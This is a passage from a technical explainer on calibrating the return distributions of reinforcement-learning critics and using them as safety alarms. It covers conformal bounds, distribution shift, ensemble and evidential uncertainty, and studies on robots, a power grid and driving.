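If the 190th score is 3, a predicted quantile of −4 becomes a bound of −7. If that score is −2, the critic's quantile estimates were too low, and the same prediction becomes a bound of −2.

The ranking argument for alarm thresholds applies here too. A new return falls below the bound only if its score takes one of the top ten of 200 places, which has a probability of 5%. With n runs and an error rate of α, the engineer takes the score with rank

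k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This works however inaccurate the critic is, but a low error rate requires many runs. For α = 0.1%, k is larger than n unless there are at least 999 runs. With exactly 999, the single worst score sets the correction. With fewer, the only bound the method can guarantee is the lowest possible return.

The stated error rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have collected. If runs are independent, a bound based on 199 runs typically has a true failure rate between about 2.5% and 8.5%. For a 0.1% bound based on 999 runs, the true failure rate exceeds 0.2% in about one set in seven.

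Like any quantile, the bound doesn't reflect how severe the losses below it are, so the correction doesn't make a CVaR estimate accurate.

### Why agents break the assumptions

The ranking argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs wouldn't change any probabilities. Complete runs with the same policy and starting conditions meet this requirement. But an alarm has to work during a run, when it is harder to calibrate.

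Steps from the same run depend on one another. Twenty runs of 100 steps provide 2,000 predictions to check, but a crash at the end of one run can lower the returns from all 100 of its steps, so the evidence is closer to 20 observations than to 2,000. An engineer could pick one random step from each run, which gives a valid bound for a random step of a new run but discards most of the data.

Long returns may also be only partly observed. If a log stops after 30 steps and γ is 0.99, the missing rewards make up 74% of the total discounted weight, even for the return from the first step. If γ is 0.8, they make up only 0.1% of the weight for the return from the first step, but 64% for the return that starts when two steps are left in the log.

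Finally, the data may come from a different policy from the one being evaluated. A hospital considering a new treatment policy has records only of what its doctors did, and the new policy would lead to different states and returns.

### Completing returns with the critic's predictions

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, tackle all of these problems. They replace each unobserved return with a *pseudo-return*, which combines k observed rewards with a random draw G̃ from the critic's predicted distribution for the state reached after them:

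pseudo-return = R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₖ₋₁ + γᵏG̃

The error score is the distance between the pseudo-return and the critic's predicted mean. The method draws short segments at random from many runs to reduce dependence between steps. It weights each segment by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so segments that would be more common in use than in the logs are drawn more often. If the new policy would take every logged action with probability 0.6 and the old policy took it with probability 0.3, a three-step segment gets a weight of 2³ = 8 and a ten-step segment gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A few long segments can therefore dominate the sample and make the result unstable.

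To reduce this instability, the method combines intervals computed from 50 or 100 random subsamples. In one setting, each interval has a target coverage of 92%, and the combined interval contains every value that lies in at least 20% of the individual intervals. If the individual intervals miss the true return 8% of the time on average, more than 80% of them miss it at most 0.08/0.8 = 10% of the time, so the combined interval covers it at least 90% of the time.

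That calculation assumes that the weights and the critic are accurate. With plenty of calibration data, Gan and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − (error in the weights) − √(2LγᵏW)

where L is the highest value that the probability density of the return can take, and W is the expected Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions in the worst state. With L = 0.2, W = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the last term is 0.40 for k = 1 and 0.15 for k = 10. Even with perfect weights, the proof then guarantees that a nominal 90% interval covers only 50% or 75% of returns. It also doesn't apply to returns that come in lumps, such as action A's 10 or −20, because they have no density.

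Actual coverage was much better. The table shows the results for nominal 90% intervals in a two-state problem, with 400 logged runs of 30 steps each:

| Observed rewards (k) | Coverage, same policy | Interval length | Coverage, new policy | Interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.78 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.24 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 91% | 8.56 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 92% | 9.00 | 93% | 8.90 |
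| 8 | 94% | 9.50 | 94% | 9.26 |

The critic's uncorrected intervals covered too few returns. The corrected ones covered close to 90% of returns, including in a problem with continuous states and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

These were mild tests. In the two-state problem, the new policy changed the chance of leaving one state from 0.4 to 0.5 and the other from 0.8 to 0.7. With k = 2 and the same policy, coverage ranged from 90% to 95% depending on the setting of the rule for combining intervals. Gan and colleagues chose that setting using long simulated runs, which an operator without a simulator couldn't do. The study also tested only 90% intervals, so the results are little evidence about events that happen once in a thousand runs.

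The method has two further weaknesses as an alarm: its intervals extend equally far above and below the predicted mean, and they have the same width in every state. The lower end is therefore always the same distance below the mean, so an alarm based on it would rank states exactly as an alarm based on the mean does. Gan and colleagues point out that the method also works with other error scores, including quantile-based ones, which could avoid this problem.

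The other weakness is that the pseudo-returns depend on the critic they are used to check. Suppose a robot's motor fails about ten steps after it overheats, and the critic has not learned this. A three-step pseudo-return that starts when the motor overheats uses the critic's estimate for everything after the third step, so it omits the failure. Calibration then finds no error when the motor overheats, which is when a warning would be most useful.

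### Calibration during training

An earlier method is circular in this way throughout, because it calibrates the critic against the critic's own training targets. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to QR-DQN's loss that pushes each quantile towards having the stated share of targets below it. It combines this with *evidential learning*, in which a network predicts a distribution over the possible means and variances of its target. The expected variance measures aleatoric uncertainty. Dividing it by ν, another output that acts like a count of observations, gives the epistemic uncertainty. If the expected variance is 4, the epistemic uncertainty is 2 when ν = 2 and 0.04 when ν = 100.

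The agent used these estimates to decide when to explore. Its best episode scored higher than the best episode of Clements and colleagues' earlier agent in four of five MinAtar games. This shows that the method can help an agent learn, but the experiments didn't measure how often real returns fell inside the intervals.

Good calibration against the targets wouldn't answer that question, because the targets contain the critic's own errors. Stutts and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning. They also switched off the random repetition of actions, partly because it interfered with calibration. Prasad left it on for the audit.

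### How precisely do the data determine a quantile?

Conformal prediction gives a range for the next return, whereas a *confidence interval* for a quantile gives a range for the true quantile, which is uncertain because the data are limited. With more data, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single point, but the returns stay as spread out as before. A monitor could use the confidence interval to judge how reliable its estimated quantile is. If the alarm limit is 0, an estimated 5% quantile of 2 ± 0.5 is reassuring because the whole interval is above the limit, while 2 ± 6 includes values well below it.

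These intervals tend to be widest in the tail. For n independent returns, the standard error of the quantile at level p is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the probability density at the quantile. Few returns land in the far tail, so the density there is low and the error is large. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the 0.1% quantile as precisely as the 10% quantile takes about 30 times as many of them.

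*Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) derives confidence intervals for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The method uses a simulator to draw n possible next states for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities, and calculates the return distribution they imply. In a test problem with five states and returns between 0 and 10, nominal 95% intervals for the 10% quantile contained the true value 91.7% of the time with n = 5 and 94.9% of the time with n = 100. The average half-width was 0.40 with n = 5 and 0.09 with n = 100.

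Even with unlimited data, quantile critics converge to a fixed point that usually differs from the true distribution. In *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026) constructed intervals for smooth averages over this fixed point. In a two-state test, nominal 95% intervals had 83–86% coverage with n = 10 and 93–97% with n = 100 or more. But the intervals shrink around the fixed point's value, so with enough data they can become very narrow and exclude the true distribution's value.

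Cheng and colleagues also show that, with m quantiles, the gap between the fixed point and the truth is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the true quantiles over a probability step of 1/(2m). With γ = 0.9 and 50 quantiles, the multiplier is 10 and the step is 1%, so if neighbouring percentiles of the return differ by up to 0.3, the gap could be as large as 3. Adding quantiles reduces this bound, but their bound on the estimation error grows with √(m/n), so four times as many quantiles may need four times as much data to keep that second bound the same.

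An operator who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval, and acts the first time it looks safe, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often the operator checks, including for data from one continuous run. After T observations, their width is proportional to √(log log T / T), compared with 1/√T for an interval meant for a single check. The extra factor is only about 1.6 after a million observations, and Cheng and Zhang proved that no interval with this property can shrink faster.

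All of these results assume a fixed policy and a finite set of states, so an engineer monitoring a neural-network critic can't yet rely on them.

### How an average hides the dangerous states

Even a bound with exactly the promised coverage can fail wherever it matters. Suppose an engineer checks a 95% lower bound in 10,000 states, of which 4% are dangerous:

| States | Number | Returns below the bound | Failure rate |
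|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,600 | 96 | 1% |
| Dangerous | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 496 | 4.96% |

The bound fails in every dangerous state but passes the test because its overall failure rate is below 5%. A conformal correction wouldn't help. Since the bound already fails less often than allowed, the correction would leave it almost unchanged or even raise it slightly.

The engineer could calibrate the dangerous states separately, but only 4% of the data would be relevant. Collecting 199 independent examples would take about 5,000 runs if each run contributed one random state. Calibrating for a 0.1% error rate would take about 25,000 runs. The engineer would also need to recognise dangerous states in advance, and in that case a simple rule might replace the monitor. Calibrating every state separately is impossible for most robots, because they never visit exactly the same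 state twice. Estimating the returns from one state therefore requires assuming that similar states have similar returns.

The same problem limits what a conformal bound can guarantee about missed alarms. Suppose a monitor checks each run once and raises an alarm when the bound is at or below a limit v. If it raises no alarm, the bound is above v, so any return at or below v is also below the bound. The monitor therefore misses a return this low in at most 5% of runs. But if only 4% of runs have returns at or below v, a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet this guarantee.

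Calibration can guarantee detections only if the error rate is lower than the rate of disasters. If one run in 1,000 ends in disaster and the monitor must catch at least 90% of disasters, the error rate can be at most 0.01%. That requires at least 9,999 calibration runs, about ten of which would end in disaster. Collecting that many runs is feasible in a good simulator but rarely with real vehicles or patients, and the guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same.

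### Correcting the scale and adding information

Calibration can correct the scale of a critic's estimates, but it can't add information they lack. Suppose three states have true CVaRs of −1, −4 and −10. If the critic predicts −2, −8 and −20, halving every estimate corrects all three. If it predicts −5 for every state, no adjustment to that number can distinguish the states. Because −5 is correct on average, a test of average accuracy would also miss the problem.

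Subtracting a constant from every estimate, as in the conformal method above, never changes which state looks worst. Neither does any rescaling that keeps the estimates in the same order, which is why Prasad's recalibration failed. New information has to come from elsewhere, such as other critics, a sensor the critic doesn't use or, as in the test with fast traffic, disagreement between networks.

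Some monitors don't need the right scale at all:

| Use of the tail estimate | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Sending the worst 1% of states to a person for review | Ranking |
| Choosing which of several similar agents to check first | Ranking |
| Setting off an alarm above a threshold taken from the scores of successful runs | Ranking |
| Setting off an alarm at a fixed loss or number of collisions | Ranking and scale |
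| Adding the predicted tail to the costs so far and comparing the total with a budget | Ranking and scale |
| Switching when the fallback's predicted tail is better than the agent's | Ranking and a scale shared by both critics |
| Telling a person the probability of failure | Ranking and scale |

In the first three cases, doubling every estimate would change nothing if the engineer recalculated the threshold from the doubled scores. But the ranking has to be right across states and runs. A critic that correctly ranks the actions within each state could still rate a safe state below a dangerous one.

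An engineer should check how well the estimates rank runs by risk before calibrating them, for example by measuring the AUC on runs with known outcomes. If the AUC is close to 0.5, rescaling won't help, because it leaves the AUC unchanged. If the AUC is high but the estimates are wrong, a few hundred held-out runs may be enough to set a useful threshold for moderately common failures.

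## What happens when deployment differs from training?

A threshold that works on held-out runs can fail when the agent moves to a new building, because the critic still predicts the returns it learned in training. Suppose a warehouse robot trained on dry floors in 90% of its runs and on wet floors in 10%, with no sensor to tell them apart. Taking a corner fast returns 10, or −20 if the robot slips. It slips 1% of the time on dry floors and 41% of the time on wet ones, or 5% overall. The critic's 10% CVaR for the turn is therefore −5, which is correct for the training mix. But the critic also predicts −5 in a warehouse where the floor is always wet, where the true value is −20, and in one where it is always dry, where the true value is 7.

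More training data from the same mix of conditions wouldn't help. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when training conditions vary, not knowing which condition applies is a large source of aleatoric uncertainty. The critic treats the floor as random on every run, but in deployment the floor stays the same, so a robot that has slipped once will probably slip again.

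### What the tail should do and what it does

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting state, the observations, the way a policy's choices become actions, the environment's response (its *dynamics*) and the rewards. A critic receives only an observation and an action, so it can miss many of these changes:

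| Change | What the predicted tail should do | What it is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's brakes wear out (dynamics) | Fall | Stay the same until the robot skids |
| A sensor overstates the distance to shelves (observations) | Fall | Rise |
| The robot meets its first ramp (unfamiliar state) | Depends on the ramp | Unpredictable |
| An update makes later driving more reckless (policy) | Fall | Stay the same for the same action |
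| The operator doubles the penalty for collisions (rewards) | Fall | Stay the same |

Just before the robot brakes, its position, speed and load are the same whether or not the brakes are worn, so the critic receives the same input as in training and gives the same output. Its prediction changes only once the robot has skidded into a state that looks different, when a fallback has less room to act. A trading agent has the same problem if a market starts to behave differently while recent prices still look ordinary. If the brakes improved instead, returns in the tail should rise, and an unchanged prediction would cause false alarms.

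A faulty sensor can mislead both the policy and the critic, because they often read the same observation. If a shelf is 1 metre away and the sensor reports 3 metres, the robot keeps its speed and the critic predicts a safe run. Harmless changes can also mislead the critic. New lighting might lower the predicted tail returns even though the robot drives as well as before.

A neural network has to extrapolate when the state or action is unfamiliar. The tail of the return distribution it predicts may then be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the prediction itself.

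The policy can change too. An engineer might fine-tune it, compress it to fit on the robot's computer or introduce a delay between decisions and movements. The predicted tail assumes that the robot will follow its training policy after the current action, so it can't reflect a change in later behaviour. It would need to be lower if the new behaviour is more dangerous and higher if it is safer.

Good results under one kind of change are weak evidence that a method will work under others. Wibowo and colleagues found that no method was best under every change, and that none of the studies they mapped had tested changes to the observations or to how the policy is executed.

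### A longer pole

For a small bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) tested whether a change in dynamics shows up in a critic's quantiles. A QR-DQN agent with ten quantiles learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart. Stan then ran the agent, without further training, for 100 episodes at each of eight other pole lengths.

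The score was the gap between the 75% and 25% quantiles for the chosen action, averaged over the second half of each episode. Stan flagged a length as different if its average gap was more than 0.01 above the gap at the trained length:

| Pole length | Quantile spread | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.5 (trained) | 0.19 | – |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | No |
| 1 | 2.18 | Yes |
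| 2 | 2.64 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.45 | Yes |
| 20 | 1.03 | Yes |

The rule flagged all the pole lengths from 2 upwards, where the agent often dropped the pole early, and did not flag the harmless changes to 0.45 and 0.55. It also flagged a length of 0.1, although the agent balanced that pole for the full 500 steps.

Stan concludes that the spread increases as the dynamics move away from training, but the numbers support this only up to a pole length of 2. At length 20 the spread is less than half its value at length 1, so an operator who used it to measure the size of the change would rank the changes in the wrong order. One possible reason is that the critic receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed, but not the pole's length. A very long pole turns slowly, so its angles and speeds may look more ordinary. Stan didn't test this explanation.

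The task also makes detection easier than usual. Nothing in it is random, so the correct spread is zero at every length, and any spread is an error in the critic. In a random environment, ordinary risk would also widen the quantiles, and the operator couldn't tell it apart from the critic's error. The experiment used one agent and one task, and compared averages over 100 episodes, which is far too slow to warn of a single fall. Its score also covers only the middle half of the distribution, so it wouldn't change if the worst outcomes became much worse while the middle stayed the same.

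### Disagreement as a second signal

The main remedy is to estimate epistemic uncertainty separately, for example by measuring how much several networks disagree, as Hoel and colleagues did in fast traffic. The predicted tail then indicates known risks, while high disagreement indicates that the predicted tail may be wrong.

Clements and colleagues give formulas for separating the two kinds of uncertainty with their pair of networks, A and B. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are their estimates of the same quantile, then

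epistemic uncertainty ≈ ½ × average of (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

aleatoric uncertainty ≈ covariance of Aᵢ and Bᵢ across the quantiles

Suppose A predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, and B predicts 6, 8, 10 and 12. Every pair differs by 4, so the epistemic uncertainty is 8. The aleatoric uncertainty is the covariance of the two sets, which is 5. If B had also predicted 2, 4, 6 and 8, the epistemic uncertainty would be 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty would still be 5. The variance of either network's quantiles is 5 in both cases, so one network alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two cases.

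Clements and colleagues proved that these estimates are right on average if the two networks are drawn at random from the networks compatible with the data, weighted by plausibility. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same kind of split with a larger ensemble, which gives a less noisy estimate of disagreement.

The proof assumes that the networks learn from observed returns. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that with bootstrapping, disagreement measures only uncertainty about the one-step target. Their two networks learned from the same targets, so if those targets omit a crash that happens ten steps later, both networks can learn the same wrong answer and their disagreement will be low.

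Evidential learning, which Stutts and colleagues used, needs only one network. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to prefer some evidential designs, because their epistemic uncertainty provably increases far from the training data. It found no comparable proof or explicit evidence that the uncertainty of a common type of ensemble shrinks as data accumulate.

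In image tests reported in *probly* (2026), evidential models were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar pictures, while ensembles were among the methods that clearly beat a single ordinary network. But such scores depend on the kind of shift in the test, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025). A ranking based on photographs may not apply to a robot with worn brakes, so an engineer would have to compare methods on the changes the robot is likely to meet.

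### Two thresholds on a robot arm

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) used an evidential critic to protect a robot while it was learning. The critic predicts both its own epistemic uncertainty and the probability of a future safety violation, with later violations counting for less. If either reaches its threshold, an action from a recovery policy replaces the proposed one. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from near-failures.

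They tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on a real robot arm that plugged in a USB connector. They set both thresholds before learning began, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. For the USB task, these were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. The changed conditions included unfamiliar objects and cable layouts on the real robot, and altered images and task arrangements in simulation. The table compares SEVI with an ensemble:

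| Task and conditions | Unsafe runs caught, SEVI | Unsafe runs caught, ensemble | Safe runs without an alarm, SEVI | Safe runs without an alarm, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, familiar | 92% | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Block, changed | 73% | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| Nut, familiar | 66% | 39% | 83% | 89% |
| Nut, changed | 48% | 34% | 83% | 85% |
| USB, familiar | 82% | 82% | 86% | 75% |
| USB, changed | 57% | 43% | 91% | 85% |

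SEVI caught at least as many unsafe runs as the ensemble in every row, but both did worse when conditions changed. Under the changed conditions, SEVI missed 43% of unsafe runs on the real robot and 52% on the simulated nut task. These miss rates are high for a safety monitor, because an uncertainty signal should help most when conditions change.

It is hard to tell how much of SEVI's accuracy comes from the second threshold. In changed conditions, a version that used only predicted risk raised no alarm in 64% of safe USB runs, compared with 91% for the full system. Adding another reason to raise an alarm can't by itself reduce false alarms, so the two versions must also have differed in some other way, such as their risk thresholds or training.

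The results during learning are more encouraging. In three-hour sessions on the real robot, the full system, which used both predicted risk and uncertainty, averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 32 when it used only predicted risk. The final policies succeeded in 83% and 66% of trials, respectively. Across all three tasks, using both signals led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. Because the robot's policy changed throughout these sessions, this is some evidence that a second signal helps when a critic has to judge a changing policy.

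Shithil and Liu also checked whether the uncertainty score reflects a lack of data. They trained the critic on 10%, 50% or all of 200 recorded runs from one region where the USB task tends to fail. The critic's uncertainty on new runs from that region fell as the training data grew.

Speed is a weaker argument for the evidential design. SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per prediction on the real robot and the ensemble took 8.2, but the robot chose only ten actions a second, so either was fast enough. SEVI predicts the probability of a violation instead of a return distribution. Its results support adding an uncertainty signal to a monitor, but they don't show how accurate a learned tail remains when conditions change.

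### Handing a power grid to an optimiser

The controller in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* sets the output of generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated electricity network. It predicts return distributions with several implicit quantile networks, each of which makes several predictions with random parts of itself switched off. The epistemic score is the average squared distance between these distributions and a central one formed by averaging their quantiles.

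When the score reaches a threshold, an optimisation program takes over from the learned policy. For the current time step, it calculates the cheapest settings that satisfy the network's modelled limits. The policy is faster, but the optimiser doesn't depend on the policy's training data.

To set the threshold, the method collects held-out states in which the learned policy does much worse than a reference controller. It then chooses the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of these states score at or below it. This limits missed alarms directly, whereas a threshold based on successful runs limits false alarms. But it requires examples of harmful conditions in advance, and the limit holds in deployment only if future harmful conditions produce similar scores. Here the examples were simulated events such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power.

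With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaching network limits in the critical states. Handing over the same share of episodes at random would remove about 76% of that cost on average, even if the optimiser always eliminated the excess. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. The score therefore selected harmful episodes better than chance, but the learned policy controlled fewer than half of the episodes.

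The critics were hardly better than simpler methods at detecting unfamiliar conditions. An ensemble of 11 critics had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.977 for a standard method that measures how common a situation's features were in familiar data. The critics were better at identifying which unfamiliar conditions did harm. The epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the excess cost from breached limits. For the simpler methods, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to −0.16 for loss of reward and from 0.04 to 0.11 for excess cost. A rare pattern of demand may be easy to handle, so a measure of rarity doesn't show whether the pattern is dangerous.

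The same study tested deliberate attacks on a smaller network. The attacker altered sensor readings such as voltages, changing each by at most 0.1 on the controller's input scale. An attacker with full access to the critic chose changes that lowered its predicted return, raised its predicted cost, or both. The epistemic score generally rose as this attack progressed. When the attacker could only query the controller, the score also rose in several hours of the day, but less consistently.

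These attacks lowered the critic's predicted return, which made them easier to notice than some attacks would be. An alarm on the lower tail might also have gone off. A stealthier attacker would look for readings that lead the policy to a harmful action while the predicted return stays high and the critics still agree. None of the attacks were designed to do this, so the results don't show that disagreement between the critics would reveal such an attack.

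### When critics are wrong together

Li and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two flow critics tracks errors in the predicted return as actions move away from the training data. They took 128 recorded state-action pairs from a simulated puzzle task and blended each action with a random one, in six steps from fully recorded to fully random. They simulated 64 continuations from each pair to measure the true mean return, then compared the critics' error with their disagreement when both received the same random starting numbers.

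The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.943, but it was calculated from only six levels, each averaged over all the pairs and eight training runs. Ranking the levels by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by error, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. This supports using disagreement as a sign of how far actions have moved from the data overall. It doesn't show that disagreement can identify which individual predictions are wrong, which an alarm has to do.

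A second diagnostic, the predicted probability of a return above the dataset's 95th percentile, had a correlation of 0.886. It complements a lower-tail alarm by measuring excessive optimism in the upper tail, which matters because an agent in an unfamiliar state may be in most danger when its critic predicts an unusually good return.

Li and colleagues' two critics also learn from one shared target, the average of their own predictions. Separate targets would remove that common source of error, but both critics would still have the same gaps in their data. The members of an ensemble may also still agree when the dynamics change. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* compared several ensembles on a simulated four-legged robot whose mass increased. PBRL and RORL failed to separate familiar masses from new ones, while EDAC and DARL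 separated them only at some stages of training.

That study's proposed method separated them consistently. It uses extra simulations with altered physics, and its training loss pushes each critic's predictions on this data away from their usual targets. The critics therefore fit the familiar data, but their predictions conflict on unfamiliar data. But the designer has to choose which physics to alter, and critics whose predictions differ for a heavier robot may still make similar predictions when a camera fails.

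With worn brakes, even a well-designed ensemble has nothing to disagree about until the robot skids, because every critic receives a familiar input. A monitor can catch such a change sooner by checking what happens after each action. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments. The version they recommend works as follows:

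1. A model learns from normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. In deployment, the detector measures how unlikely the observed next state was according to the model.
3. It compares this score with the usual score at the same time step of normal runs.
4. It averages the result over the last 20 steps and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

A more complex version, which also predicted each state from the one after it, had the highest AUC, 0.958. The simpler version had a similar AUC and detected changes sooner. The complex version raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones, which is far too many for a robot that makes thousands of decisions a day.

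The third step matters because scores drift even in normal runs. When Mittag and colleagues compared the later part of a normal run with its beginning, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find a fault that didn't exist. In an earlier study, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once they compared scores at matching times. Predicted returns drift too, because fewer rewards remain as an episode nears its end. An engineer who tests a tail-based alarm by introducing a fault halfway through each run could mistake this drift for a response to the fault.

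The critic is still needed alongside the transition check, because the check can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. The check can also miss an agent that has entered an unfamiliar area where its movements are still predictable, though disagreement between critics might reveal this. An alarm from the check is best read as a sign that the tail of the critic's return distribution may no longer apply.

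### Thresholds that move

A monitor can also respond to changing conditions by adjusting its threshold. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does this for simulated driving. The car has a budget for safety costs, which increase when it gets too close to other vehicles. At each step, the largest acceptable cost is

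threshold = (unspent budget / steps remaining) × g

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If an action's cost would exceed the threshold, the system replaces it with a safer one. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and g = 1, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the threshold falls to 2/50 = 0.04, and dense traffic with g = 0.5 would halve that to 0.02.

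Across four driving tasks and four levels of change in traffic, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% with no protection to 0.7% with an adjusted threshold. A fixed threshold might have prevented many of the same collisions, so the result doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed. The method also measured risk by distance to other vehicles, rather than predicting it from the tail of a learned return distribution.

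Dividing the unused budget by the remaining steps can raise the threshold sharply near the end. If the car has used none of its budget after 95 steps, the threshold rises to 10/5 = 2, or 20 times its initial value. The total stays within budget, but a single late action can use a large part of it. A designer who wants to prevent individual dangerous actions would need to add a fixed upper limit on the threshold.

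For a tail-based alarm, g would be the more useful part, because the critic may lack or misjudge information about traffic density. If the predicted tail stays the same while traffic becomes more dangerous, a stricter threshold can still trigger the alarm. But the designer has to know in advance which measurements signal danger. A threshold that depends on traffic density won't respond to worn brakes, for example.

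Resetting the threshold regularly from recent runs would avoid having to choose such measurements, but it could hide gradual deterioration. If the brakes wear slightly each week and the risk scores rise with them, each new threshold will be a little higher than the last, and the alarm may never go off. Comparing recent scores with those from the original calibration runs would reveal the trend, but only if the critic's predictions respond to the wear.

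## How well do these signals work on robots?

Engineers have used learned return distributions on robots that walk, fly and drive, mostly to make them more cautious. Alarms that warn of robot failures usually use a simpler signal, the probability that the current attempt will fail. Several of these alarms detect most failures in tests, but whether they help depends as much on how the robot responds as on the alarm itself.

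### Robots trained to be cautious

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that lets an operator change the robot's caution as it walks. During training in simulation, a critic predicts quantiles of the return, and the algorithm reduces them to a weighted average before it updates the policy. A setting β determines the weights. The worst fraction τ of outcomes gets a total weight of

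g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. This is the Wang metric, which comes from insurance pricing. With β = 0, the worst 5% of outcomes get 5% of the weight. With β = 1.5, the most cautious setting in training, they get 44%, and the best 5% get less than 0.1%. The policy receives β as an input, so a single network learns the whole range of behaviour.

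Schneider and colleagues then commanded the real robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Step height | Setting | Stayed put | Tried and failed | Climbed the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Bold | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
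| 41 cm | Bold | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot never climbed the higher step, and the cautious setting kept it from trying in six of seven trials. Caution was less useful on the lower step, which the robot could sometimes climb. There it failed four times with the cautious setting and three times with the bold one, though it tried more often with the bold one. With seven or eight trials per setting, only the result for the higher step is clear.

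The critic's distribution evidently contained enough information to train different behaviours, but this doesn't show that its quantiles were accurate. Schneider and colleagues leave the comparison with true returns to future research. The robot doesn't use the critic when it walks, because the policy alone sets the joint positions. An engineer who wanted an alarm would have to run the critic alongside the policy and test the critic's predictions separately.

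Using these signals on a real robot can be difficult, because designers often give the critic information that the robot lacks. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation* (Groom, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated Toyota robot with a wheeled base and an arm. A teacher policy learns using a precise height map of the surroundings, and a student policy then learns to copy it using a depth camera. In the navigation task, the critic also receives the exact position of a moving obstacle. This critic couldn't run on the real robot, so an alarm would need a new one trained on camera images.

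The cautious students did about as well overall as students trained to maximise the mean. They differed when Groom and colleagues ran 800 attempts at one difficult task, picking up a cube near the edge of the robot's reach. Cautious settings had better returns in the worst 20% of attempts, while bold settings had a better average because the robot grasped the cube sooner and spent longer at the goal. This confirms that training on a predicted tail can improve the actual tail. The study didn't compare the predicted returns with the actual ones, so this is evidence about the policy, not about the accuracy of the predictions.

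Groom and colleagues also trained policies on CVaR, and these broke down in the navigation task at levels below 5%. They suspect that such a small part of the distribution gives noisy estimates. In the cube task, they couldn't train a CVaR policy at all. CVaR also did worse than the Wang metric on the simulated ANYmal. Schneider and colleagues suspect this is because CVaR ignores the distribution outside the tail. An alarm for rare accidents would have to rely on the low levels at which the navigation policies broke down.

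### A fast car with several critics

Groom and colleagues acknowledge that trusting one critic's distribution assumes all uncertainty is aleatoric. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) dropped that assumption for a one-tenth-scale car that learned to drive fast off-road. They trained several critics separately, pooled their predicted distributions and computed the CVaR of the result.

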